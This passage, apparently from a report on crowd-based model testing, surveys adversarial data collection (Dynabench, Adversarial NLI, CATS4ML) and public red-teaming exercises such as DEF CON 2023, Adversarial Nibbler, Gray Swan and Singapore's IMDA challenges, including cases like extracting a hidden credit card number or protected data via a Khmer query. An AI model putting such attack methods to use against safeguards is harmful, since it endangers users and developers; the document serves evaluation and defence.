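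A worker earned 50 cents for a hateful page that the classifier called harmless with a probability of 100%, and 37.5 cents if the probability was 75%. The researchers also paid a small bonus when the classifier was right but had low confidence. Under this formula, a hateful page that the classifier called hateful with a probability of 60% would earn the worker 20 cents.

The researchers compared the workers' submissions with ordinary inspection, in which they grouped pages into equal ranges of the classifier's score and checked the same number from each. This finds more errors than checking pages at random, because it includes more pages on which the classifier is unsure.

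| Classifier | Errors among inspected pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These rates don't show which method finds more errors per hour or per dollar, because an inspector reads whatever page comes up, while a worker can look at several pages and submit the most promising one. The difference in the kind of error is more informative. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless, while most errors from the inspection were near misses.

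The errors the workers found also followed patterns. When the researchers trained a new classifier on some of them, it could tell hateful pages from harmless ones among the rest, which would be unlikely if the errors were isolated. But it did poorly on the errors found by inspection, and a classifier trained on those did poorly on the errors the workers found. A developer who replaced inspection with a crowd would therefore find some new weaknesses but miss some that inspection would have caught.

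### Searching an existing collection

The CATS4ML challenge asked people to search a set of photographs instead of the web. Its organisers chose about two dozen labels, such as "muffin", "lipstick" and "Thanksgiving", and 1.3 million images from Open Images, a public collection in which a machine assigned most of the labels. Participants browsed the images, uploaded lists of images with labels, and waited for their scores to appear on a leaderboard.

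An image-label pair earned credit if human raters disagreed with the average score from several models. *CATS4ML* (2021), a set of slides for participants, gives the example of a picture of a bagel that could earn credit twice, once because the models labelled it a doughnut and once because they didn't label it a bagel. A picture of a muffin that the models labelled correctly earned none. Aroyo and Paritosh wanted unaltered photographs because images with artificial noise mainly show how a model behaves under deliberate attack.

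Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* that only ten people submitted pairs, more than 14,000 in total. Of these, 13,683 followed the rules, but 3,015 of those (22%) were duplicates. More than a quarter of the remaining 10,668 pairs used the label "bird". The researchers collected at least 19 human ratings for each pair and ran six image models on it. They counted the raters as agreeing if at least 66% gave the same answer.

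| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raters did not agree on the answer | 4,104 | 38.5% |
| Raters agreed, and all six models were right | 1,784 | 16.7% |
| Raters agreed, and one to five models were wrong | 4,070 | 38.2% |
| Raters agreed, and all six models were wrong | 710 | 6.7% |

Of the 10,668 submitted pairs, 45% were clear errors for at least one model. This is a high rate for people who had no model to experiment with, but a developer who treated every submission as an error would have counted more than twice the true number.

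Raters also chose reasons for the errors. Of the 710 pairs that defeated every model, 55% involved something that looked like the label, such as a bat for "bird", 33% involved unusual depictions, and 30% involved misleading backgrounds. Some pairs fell into more than one group. These reasons could serve as slice hypotheses, but they reflect the habits of ten people. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, the organisers' account of the challenge, presents a set of failure modes and a benchmark drawn from the same submissions.

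### Helping people write errors

Writing a new sentence that defeats a model takes more effort than picking a photograph. Fu, Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this effort with a system called Challenge.AI (*Challenge AI's Mind*, 2018). They tested it on a classifier that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. A worker typed a sentence of at least five words and saw the classifier's label and its probability. The system could also colour each word to show which label that word made more likely. In one of the researchers' examples, a worker calls crowdsourcing "excellent", sees that this word accounts for the positive label, and changes it to "effective". The classifier then switches to "neutral".

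In the experiment, 112 workers wrote 555 sentences, and judges confirmed that 183 of them defeated the classifier. Some workers had the coloured words and started from an editable sentence that the classifier had already got wrong. They took 56.4 seconds per sentence, 13.8% less than the 65.4 seconds taken by workers who had an empty box and no colours. The two groups' success rates were almost the same, at 38.2% and 37.7%.

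The explanations may not have saved any time. The faster group had both explanations and sentences to edit, and Fu and colleagues suggest that editing a sentence may take less time than writing one. They also suspect that workers didn't understand the colours. A developer with a limited budget could start by giving workers sentences to edit, which is much easier to set up than explanations.

Five AI developers looked through the errors afterwards. One found two misclassified sentences that mentioned Trump but couldn't tell whether the classifier was biased, because the system had kept only the errors. Fu and colleagues concluded that a system should also keep the attempts that fail to fool the classifier.

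### Repeated rounds against an improving model

After a developer retrains a model on the errors a crowd found, the crowd can search for new ones. The best-known data set built this way is Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a sentence and decides whether the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Each worker received a passage and a required answer, such as "contradicts", and had to write a sentence that made that answer correct but led the model to choose a different one.

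In the first of three rounds, the target was a version of BERT (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021, *Dynabench*). In the second and third, workers faced groups of models based on RoBERTa, BERT's stronger successor. The researchers had trained these models on ordinary data and on the examples from earlier rounds. Retraining made new errors harder to find, and in the later rounds fewer than one attempt in ten produced an error that other people confirmed. But models that scored above 90% on ordinary inference data still scored no more than 50% on the examples from the second and third rounds.

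Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, a public website for running such rounds, starting with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. A contributor sees the model's answer with its probabilities and can check which words influenced it most. Other people then verify the errors. The researchers propose measuring a model's quality by the share of attempts that fool it.

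The success rate depends heavily on who is trying to fool the model. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to succeed much more often than crowdworkers, and used trained analysts instead of crowdworkers for hate speech. Comparing two models by their success rates therefore makes sense only if similar people, with similar pay, have tested both. In an earlier project on question answering, people also needed more time to find each valid error when the model was stronger. The models in all these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so a developer testing a newer one will probably pay more per error.

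*Dynatask* (2022) describes tasks that other teams later set up on Dynabench, including one that used only its leaderboard and testing service and had not yet collected data there. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that most Dynabench tasks didn't report how well people performed. Without that number, it's hard to know whether a low score means the model is weak or the questions are unreasonable.

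Three rounds may also be too few to show long-run effects. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) therefore ran 20 rounds of a small version of the inference task, with only ten passages. They divided workers into three groups of just over 100 people. One group wrote sentences without a model, another tried to defeat a model that never changed, and the third tried to defeat a model that the researchers retrained after every round, about once a day. Workers defeated the unchanging model at a fairly constant rate but succeeded less and less often against the retrained one.

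### Ambiguous answers counted as errors

In the CATS4ML results, apparent errors often involved questions without a clear answer. The problem was worst for some ordinary words, such as "bird". Raters failed to agree on 52% of the pairs with that label, because it wasn't obvious whether it covered a painting, a team mascot or a roast chicken. The figure for "chopsticks" was only 8%.

The answer could also depend on who the raters were. For one drawing, 92% of American raters said it showed a bird, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure. The wording of the question mattered too. When Parrish and colleagues asked a second group of raters whether the machine was right, instead of whether the label fitted, 36% of 8,326 pairs moved to a different category. Nearly all moved into or out of the "ambiguous" category, and only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no. A developer can therefore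 put some trust in a strong majority, but much less in a narrow one.

Payment can encourage workers to look for inputs that people disagree about. Suppose a worker earns 50 cents whenever a majority of five judges disagrees with the model, and each judge has a 10% chance of making a mistake on a clear input. If the model is right about a clear input, a claim that it is wrong would succeed about 1% of the time and earn about half a cent on average. If an input divides people evenly, the claim would succeed half the time and earn 25 cents on average. Requiring four of the five judges to disagree with the model would lower the chance of success on an evenly divided input to 19%.

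Wallace and colleagues used a strict rule of this kind, keeping a sentence only if three judges out of three, or four out of five, agreed on its label. Writers earned the bonus only for errors that passed this check. The judges didn't see the writer's label, and nobody could both write and judge. The check removed 30% of the sentences by people who had no model to defeat and 37% of those by people who faced the retrained model, so trying to defeat a model produced somewhat more sentences with doubtful labels.

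Challenge.AI instead kept doubtful errors and ranked them lower, using a severity score:

severity = ½ × share of judges who chose the majority answer + ½ × the model's confidence

If the model is 90% confident in a wrong answer, the severity is 0.95 when all five judges agree and 0.75 when only three do. One developer agreed that a model's mistake isn't severe if people find the sentence ambiguous too. But an ambiguous sentence can still rank above a clear one if the model was very confident about the ambiguous sentence and unsure about the clear one.

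It seems best to report ambiguous inputs separately from clear errors rather than discard them all. Aroyo and Paritosh argue that evaluation data already contains too few of the ambiguous cases that occur in real use, and high confidence on a picture that people disagree about may also be a fault in the model.

### Contrived inputs

People who are paid to defeat a model may write things that no ordinary user would. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured how trying to defeat a model changes what people write. They randomly assigned workers to three groups, which all wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages that contained the answers. One group tried to defeat BERT, another tried to defeat a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third had no model. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. Because the assignment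 was random, any differences between the groups beyond chance must come from the model and the bonus for defeating it.

A few workers wrote puzzles about the passage's wording, against the instructions. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the passage. The checkers threw out most such questions, but some remained in the data. Checkers can easily miss a contrived question if they are told to check only whether it has a correct answer.

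Kiela and colleagues defend the use of unusual inputs by arguing that a model's worst behaviour matters more than its average behaviour in critical uses. This is convincing for a hate-speech filter, because some people will try to get round it. It is less convincing for a program that answers customers' questions, where a developer with limited time should probably fix common failures first.

Giving workers real sentences to edit can make their inputs more varied. On Dynabench, some workers wrote sentences from scratch to defeat a sentiment classifier, while others edited a sentence from a real review. Those who edited usually made substantial changes, and their sentences were more varied than those written from scratch. *Dynatask* mentions another team that added prompts to make its workers' text more natural and diverse. Editing bases each input on something a real person wrote, though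 it may also keep workers close to subjects already in the developer's data.

### Many copies of one trick

A worker who has found one way to defeat a model can often use it again. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* warns that contributors may concentrate on a few properties of the model and overemphasise rare events. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, the mix of questions changed when workers tried to defeat a model. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to try to defeat BERT and 50 of those that did defeat it. BERT was probably good at finding dates, and the workers seem to have noticed this and switched to other questions.

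A trick that fools a model is less likely to work again after the model is retrained. Wallace and colleagues compared each sentence with the most similar other sentence in its set, using a score that is higher when more wording matches. The average score was 41.2 for sentences written without a model, 41.9 for those written against an unchanging model and 39.5 for those written against a retrained one. The differences are small, but they suggest that trying to defeat a model makes people more inventive only if the model changes.

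Payment matters as well. Kaushik and colleagues paid 75 cents for five questions and a flat bonus of 15 cents for each one that defeated the model. Suppose a worker on a similar bonus needs 20 minutes to discover a new trick and one minute to write each further example of it. Compare this with a scheme that pays $2 for the first error of a new kind, 15 cents for each of the next four, and nothing for any more. In two hours, the worker could earn the following bonuses:

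| What the worker does | Errors | Kinds of error | Flat bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one trick | 101 | 1 | $15.15 | $2.60 |
| Finds a new trick after every five errors | 25 | 5 | $3.75 | $13.00 |

With the flat bonus, the worker earns four times as much by repeating one trick as by looking for new ones. The novelty bonus makes looking for new tricks pay five times as much as repetition, and the developer learns about five weaknesses for less money. The four extra examples are worth paying for because they help show whether the weakness is real.

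The limit on repeats is essential because without it, the worker could still earn $17.00 by repeating one trick, more than the $13.00 for finding five. Spending 20 minutes on a new trick means giving up 20 repeats worth $3 in total, so without the limit, the novelty bonus would have to exceed $3.

Attenberg and colleagues' payment rule doesn't solve this problem, because a worker who finds one kind of page on which the classifier is confident but completely wrong can earn 50 cents for every further example. Challenge.AI came closer by paying five cents for an error and another five if the error belonged to a category that the developers had requested, such as sentences with both positive and negative feelings. This steers people towards a suspected weakness but doesn't pay extra for kinds of error that the developers haven't thought of.

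Paying workers a bonus for finding new kinds of error requires a way to decide which errors are new. A program could compare embeddings, but these mostly reflect the topic, so a worker could reuse the same trick on a new topic and collect the bonus again. People would judge better but cost more. Workers also need to see which kinds of error others have already reported, or they may spend 20 minutes rediscovering one and earn almost nothing.

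### Errors that defeat only one model

A test built from one model's errors can make that model look worse than other models. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong, including 12 that both get wrong. On a test made of the first model's 20 errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 40%, although they were equally accurate on the original 100 questions. A test made of the second model's errors would reverse the scores.

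In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in real data. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most of the models they trained did about as well as guessing, though the largest ones did better. The model based on RoBERTa-large, the network the workers had been trying to defeat, scored markedly below chance, even though the researchers had trained a fresh copy. Errors can therefore be partly specific to a model's design and early training, not just to one finished version of it.

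The evidence on crowds is limited, because Phang and colleagues had only two crowd-written collections and two of the target models to examine. They ran a much larger experiment on an algorithm that removes easy questions from existing tests. The ranking of 18 models changed depending on which of them the algorithm used to decide which questions were easy. The algorithm also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed. Crowd-written tests raise similar concerns, but they may not disturb rankings as much, because people write new questions instead of filtering old ones.

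Phang and colleagues recommend testing a range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model used to collect it. Dynabench used two models with different designs as targets for the fourth round of inference data. CATS4ML's average over several models serves a similar purpose.

These remedies matter most to people who compare models or build public benchmarks. A developer about to release one model wants to know about its errors even if no other model makes them, and averaging over several models could hide those errors. The developer should therefore ask the crowd for inputs that defeat the model it plans to release, and use a different test to compare that model with competitors.

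### Training on the errors

Training a model on the errors that a crowd has found gives mixed results. Kaushik and colleagues trained three kinds of model on equal numbers of questions from their experiment. Models trained on questions written to defeat a model usually did better on other tests made up of such questions. For example, RoBERTa scored about 6 to 10 points higher on three of these tests after training on questions that had defeated BERT than after training on ordinary ones.

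BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 other question-answering data sets after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to defeat it, and the gap was above 10 points on several. Adding the crowd's questions to a larger set of existing data narrowed the differences but didn't give a clear advantage.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round wasn't enough. In their experiment, sentences written without a model gave better results for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the sentences written against the retrained model worked better. The researchers tested the models on nearly 1,000 new sentences about the same ten passages, written by experts who weren't trying to defeat a model. The model trained on the third group's sentences made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on sentences written without a model. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared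 with 93.2% for people. ALBERT, a newer model that the workers hadn't faced, also gained from the third group's sentences.

This conflicts with Kaushik and colleagues less than it might seem to, because the improvement was on the same ten passages. On two outside tests, the models trained on the three groups' sentences did about equally well, and none did noticeably better than the original model. Each sentence written against a model also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Repeated rounds seem worthwhile when a developer knows what material the model will handle, but there is less reason to expect them to make the model more reliable on other material.

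Unsuccessful attempts can also be useful for training. Kaushik and colleagues compared training on questions that had defeated a model with training on a random selection of everything the same workers had written while trying to defeat it. The random selection usually gave better results, even on tests designed to be difficult. A developer who pays only for questions that defeat the model should still save the rest.

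## Asking a crowd to test a generative model before release

A generative model, which writes text or makes images, can respond to the same request in many ways, so testers usually have no single correct answer to check against. A recipe with peanuts is fine for most people but dangerous for someone who has just told the model about a nut allergy. People also disagree about whether a joke is offensive or a picture shows a stereotype.

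Generative models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. If a request leads to a harmful reply 10% of the time, someone who sends it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no harmful reply. A developer who receives a report of a failure should therefore run the request many times before dismissing the report.

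Developers call this kind of testing red teaming, a term from computer security for attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Three early projects, from 2022 and 2023, tried different ways of doing it with a crowd. The models they tested are out of date, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current ones, but most of the same problems arise in later exercises.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

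*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States to attack its chatbots. Most came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Anthropic told them to get the chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" but let them choose the topic and didn't define "harmful". The chatbot gave two replies at every turn, and the tester picked the more harmful one. If each reply has a 10% chance of being harmful, showing two raises the chance that at least one is harmful to 19%. At the end, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

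The researchers also used the testers' choices to train a "preference model" that predicts which of two replies a tester would find less harmful. They used this model to build two safeguards. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes 16 replies and shows only the two that the preference model scores as least harmful. In reinforcement learning, the developers adjust the chatbot itself so that its replies get better scores.

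The testers made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes, with and without these safeguards. Rejection sampling made the chatbots hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues suspect this was because those chatbots tended to give evasive answers. The main finding was that chatbots trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger. But this trend appeared only in the preference model's scores, which the researchers had trained these chatbots to raise. The testers' own ratings, which are more independent evidence, showed no clear trend with size.

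The crowd was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, and some testers reused a template, changing only a word or two each time. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and they say it is unclear how much guidance to give. A list of topics might have led someone to try code, but it might also have discouraged unexpected attacks, such as a small group that sought misinformation in subtle ways.

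### Adversarial Nibbler

In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) describe a public contest they ran to find weaknesses in image generators. They wanted requests that look safe but produce unsafe images, such as a request for toys that produces a picture of real guns. They advertised on social media and a data-science site and held six events at universities. Instead of money, they offered places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish.

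The contest ran on the Dynabench website from July to October 2023. A participant typed a request and saw up to 12 images from five models, without knowing which model had made each image. If an image was unsafe, the participant could submit it, say what kind of harm it showed and which group it affected, and rewrite the request to describe what the image actually showed.

Five professional raters then judged each submission. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the request safe and the image unsafe. To discourage repetition, the organisers multiplied each participant's total by a score for the variety of their requests and of the failures they found.

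Of the 214 people who tried at least one request, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of requests and images. One person supplied more than a third of the pairs. About 70% of the images were unsafe, but a majority of raters considered the request safe in only about half of the pairs. The organisers wanted safe requests that produced unsafe images, and the published percentages imply that only about 31% of the pairs met both conditions.

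The contest also tested automatic filters. In about a third of the pairs, the text filters passed a request that most raters did not consider safe. The image filters did the same for about 10% of the images. A developer who plans to release a model with filters can use a crowd to test both together.

### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

The largest of the three projects took place at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names eight developers whose models the public could attack, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The 21 tasks included getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or misstate a law. Each contestant had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Contestants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and graders accepted or rejected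 them. The top three contestants each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Graders accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or 42%, although the slides give 45%. ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths and 61% for made-up places, but only 20% for getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts.

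Chatbots were much more likely to go along with a false assumption in a question. One contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves, though Qatar isn't a significant producer. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), points out that ordinary users can cause such failures by accident, because they often mention their beliefs when they ask for help. This makes the failure more important for most products than one that requires an elaborate attack.

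Coverage was uneven because contestants chose their own tasks. They had 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 191 about whether a chatbot treated majority and minority groups inconsistently. The eight systems were also hard to compare, since some were research models with little safety training and others had extra layers of protection.

### Bounties and longer contests

At the next year's convention, 495 people tested a single language model, OLMo. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this event as less flashy and more procedural. Participants wrote "flaw reports" on behaviour that fell outside the model's documented purpose and scope. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), they prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool as bounties for finding flaws.

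Judges can compare a reply with the model's documentation, which partly makes up for the lack of a right answer. However, a model whose developer promises very little will have few flaws by this standard. The organisers avoided that problem by deliberately writing claims that no model could live up to.

A much larger contest tested language models as agents. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, held it with the UK's AI Security Institute over a month in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers paid $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.80 per success. But they had chosen the behaviours in advance, so the contest mostly showed how easily people could cause harms the organisers already had in mind.

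Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that governments should run public exercises too. They say that companies' internal teams may lack diversity and tend to use the developers' own categories of harm, and that smaller companies may be unable to do internal testing. Some of these researchers helped organise such exercises, so they aren't neutral, but the evidence from Anthropic's crowd and from Singapore supports their point that internal testing leaves gaps.

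They also describe a way to find skilled testers. An online exercise in 2024, open to any adult living in the United States, enrolled 457 people. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, which tested office software from four companies at a security conference. Ganguli and colleagues found that some people were much better at red teaming than others, so an open first round followed by a second round for high scorers seems a sensible use of a limited budget.

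### Languages and cultures

The early crowds came mostly from North America. All of Anthropic's testers lived in the United States, and of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white and 74 had a college degree. Website statistics suggest that 58% of Adversarial Nibbler's participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, to test four language models for stereotypes, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The organisers began with categories from an American test of bias and asked the experts which mattered most in their own countries. Participants from five of the nine countries put prejudice about people from particular regions in their top three,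 although the American test has no such category. Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants were concerned about bias against young people rather than old people.

The experts had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model. They flagged replies they thought showed bias, first in English and then in a language of their own country. Trained annotators accepted or rejected each flag.

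| Language | Flagged replies | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

IMDA takes this as a sign that the models' protections are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills may have affected the result. Part of the 18-point gap could also come from different marking standards, because people affiliated with IMDA marked the English replies, while each country's own annotator marked those in its language.

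Another 308 people, from seven countries, took part online a month later. Annotators accepted 60.8% of the replies these participants flagged, compared with 60.4% for the experts overall. The experts each found about 25 accepted replies in half a day, while the online participants each found about six over 12 days. The online participants could log in whenever they liked and may have spent very little time on it, so these numbers don't show how much expertise helped.

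Recognising some failures required knowing the language. In one conversation, Thai testers gave a model an incorrect, insulting explanation of a Thai saying about older women, and the model repeated it as fact. A reviewer who read only a translation would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

In IMDA's second challenge, held in 2026, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to get simulated apps to reveal protected data. In an example from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked immediately on the same app. This is a single case that the organisers chose to highlight, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* says the full report also concludes that the weaknesses are more pronounced in regional languages. A developer who plans to release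 a model in several languages should therefore recruit testers for each of them.

### Disagreement about harm

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks on the same 0-to-4 scale the testers had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two judges) of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's ratings.

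In Adversarial Nibbler, agreement depended heavily on the kind of harm. For each label, the table shows how many images received it from participants and how many received it from at least three of the five professional raters.

| Kind of harm | Participants | At least three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
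| Hate symbols, hate groups or harassment | 36 | 4 |

A developer who kept only the majority's labels would conclude that the models had almost no problem with stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants.

Participants and raters may also have understood the questions differently. Participants said that 89 images affected people of a particular age group, while at least three raters said so for 1,173 images. The raters may have recorded the ages of the people in the pictures rather than who was harmed. If they misread other questions in a similar way, the gap of 407 to 3 overstates the disagreement about stereotypes.

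IMDA tried to settle more of this in advance by consulting experts on what counted as harmful in each country and training annotators on borderline cases for half a day. The annotators marked only 17 of the 2,209 flagged replies as disputed, but each language had so few annotators that many disagreements may have gone undetected.

IMDA's report describes several doubtful cases. In one, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. Someone flagged this as not inclusive enough, although many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Other testers made a model choose which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes. The model may have picked whichever group came first, which a tester could check by swapping the order.

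Developers should probably keep every judge's rating, along with the judge's language and relevant background, instead of only the majority verdict. If most judges from the group shown in a picture find it insulting and other judges don't, the developer needs to know about both reactions.

### Failure rates and ordinary use

The success rates from these exercises can't be compared directly, because the organisers counted different things.

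| Exercise | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Attacks, as rated by the testers | about 35% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Submitted conversations | 42% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | All conversations | 15% |
| Singapore, 2024, in person | Flagged replies | 60% |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | All attempts | 3.4% |

People submit the attempts they think worked, so rates based on submissions are higher. Like ProbeLLM's error rates, these figures don't measure how often a model would fail in normal use.

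The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in a pilot called ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, which went through three kinds of test: a fixed set of questions, red teaming and field testing. In field testing, people used an application for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal or a trip. Red teamers worked on the same three subjects (meals, travel and television) but tried to make the application break its rules, for example by revealing the ending of a television series.

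NIST (2025) published example results for three applications. The table shows each application's score for breaking its rules, where 10 is the highest risk. NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but the scores in each row are for the same application in different tests.

| Application | Fixed questions | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
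| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

All three had higher scores under red teaming than in ordinary use, but the difference ranged from 0.45 points for the travel planner to 2.14 for the television guide. A developer therefore can't estimate the risk in ordinary use by subtracting a fixed amount from a red-teaming score. The scores aren't failure rates, and the field testers were still following instructions, so the pilot gives only a rough idea of real use.

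When judges considered whether an application had broken its rules, 15% of their initial answers were "unable to determine", even though a rule about spoilers is far more concrete than one about stereotypes.

### Short sessions and single requests

Contestants at DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which left less than two and a half minutes per task if they attempted them all. The participant in Singapore who succeeded in English after about 65 minutes would have run out of time. Short sessions therefore favour weaknesses that people can find quickly, and a task that nobody completes may be possible with more time.

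*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends public participation partly to make people more aware of how these systems can fail. That is a good reason to hold a public event, but it doesn't help a developer learn what a patient attacker could do. Gray Swan's contest is more useful for that because it gave participants a month.

Singapore's first challenge limited testers to three messages per attempt. They earned three points for succeeding with one message, two points for two and one point for three. 86% of the successes took only one message. IMDA presents this as evidence that bias is easy to find, but the scoring must have contributed to the high percentage.

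IMDA preferred single messages because they are easier to turn into a standard test. They work well enough for finding stereotypes, which can show up in a single reply, but are much less suitable for testing an agent, which might carry out 19 steps correctly and delete the wrong file on the twentieth. To find failures like that, testers need access to the whole system, including its tools, and enough time for it to finish the work.

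### Effects on the testers

Red teamers may spend hours reading hateful or violent material, and their reviewers have to read it too. After asking professionals who had managed similar work for advice, Ganguli and colleagues warned red teamers about the material, let them avoid upsetting topics and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers, who hadn't written the conversations they read, could preview and skip any of them. They also had a shared chat channel and were paid at least $20 an hour so that they wouldn't have to meet a quota.

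The researchers then surveyed the reviewers, who rated their feelings from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several reviewers said they enjoyed the work. These results are encouraging, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people. Answering was optional, and anyone who found the work distressing may have left or ignored the survey.

The professionals had also advised paying for time instead of output. Anthropic did this for the reviewers, but it paid the Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues think the site's incentives encouraged the repetitive attacks, so paying by the hour might have improved both the data and the working conditions.

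Protecting testers can make the results less representative. Dynabench projects usually have participants check one another's submissions, but Quaye and colleagues thought it would be unethical to require this with disturbing images. They instead hired 14 professional raters with access to support, so the group judging stereotypes was less diverse. A future contest could let participants volunteer to check only the kinds of images they feel able to look at.

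NIST avoided most of the problem by using television spoilers as a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information, so the red teamers could attack the safeguards without reading anything upsetting. But an application that withholds spoilers won't necessarily protect medical records, so a developer would still need to test the real safeguards with a smaller, well-supported group.

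## Combining automated grouping with human search

A clustering program can sort a million inputs, but people have to label which answers are wrong. They can judge only one answer at a time, and a crowd searching unaided tends to repeat the tricks it already knows. Researchers have combined software and people in three main ways. In the first, an algorithm groups unlabelled inputs and selects which ones people check, which suits a developer with plenty of data and little time for labelling. In the second, people describe the failures they see and software groups the descriptions, which works best when many people understand the model's input and output. In the third, a person and a program take turns, each building on failures the other has found, which suits a small team that can query the model as often as it likes.

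### Choosing which groups to check

Unlike Domino, Lakkaraju and colleagues' method needs labels only for the inputs it selects, and it works on any model that gives an answer and a confidence. The developer names a class in which wrong answers are costly, and the program searches the inputs that the model put in that class with high confidence (above 65% in the experiments).

The program first divides these inputs into groups with short descriptions, such as "contains 'great' and doesn't contain 'boring'". It starts from a long list of candidate descriptions and repeatedly picks the one with the highest ratio of

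ungrouped inputs that the description covers / penalty

The penalty is small if the description is short and the inputs it covers have similar features, receive similar confidence from the model, and differ from the inputs under other descriptions. Confidence matters because the model probably uses the same logic on inputs that look alike and get the same confidence.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on models with deliberately biased training data. One model learned to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and non-black cats, so it confidently labeled white and brown dogs as cats. The program concentrated the errors in fewer groups than k-means did. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread over the groups, was 32% to 37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes.

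The program then has to decide which group a person should check next. This is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group is a machine, and each check pays 1 for an unknown unknown and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the labelling. After checking one input from every group, the program picks the group with the highest score:

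score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of checks so far and *n* is the number in that group. This balances past success against exploration in the same way as the rule that Huang and colleagues use in ProbeLLM, but a person marks the answers instead of a language model.

Suppose there are two clusters of 500 inputs, A and B, and a person has time for ten checks. If every check takes the same amount of time, the time per check doesn't affect the choice.

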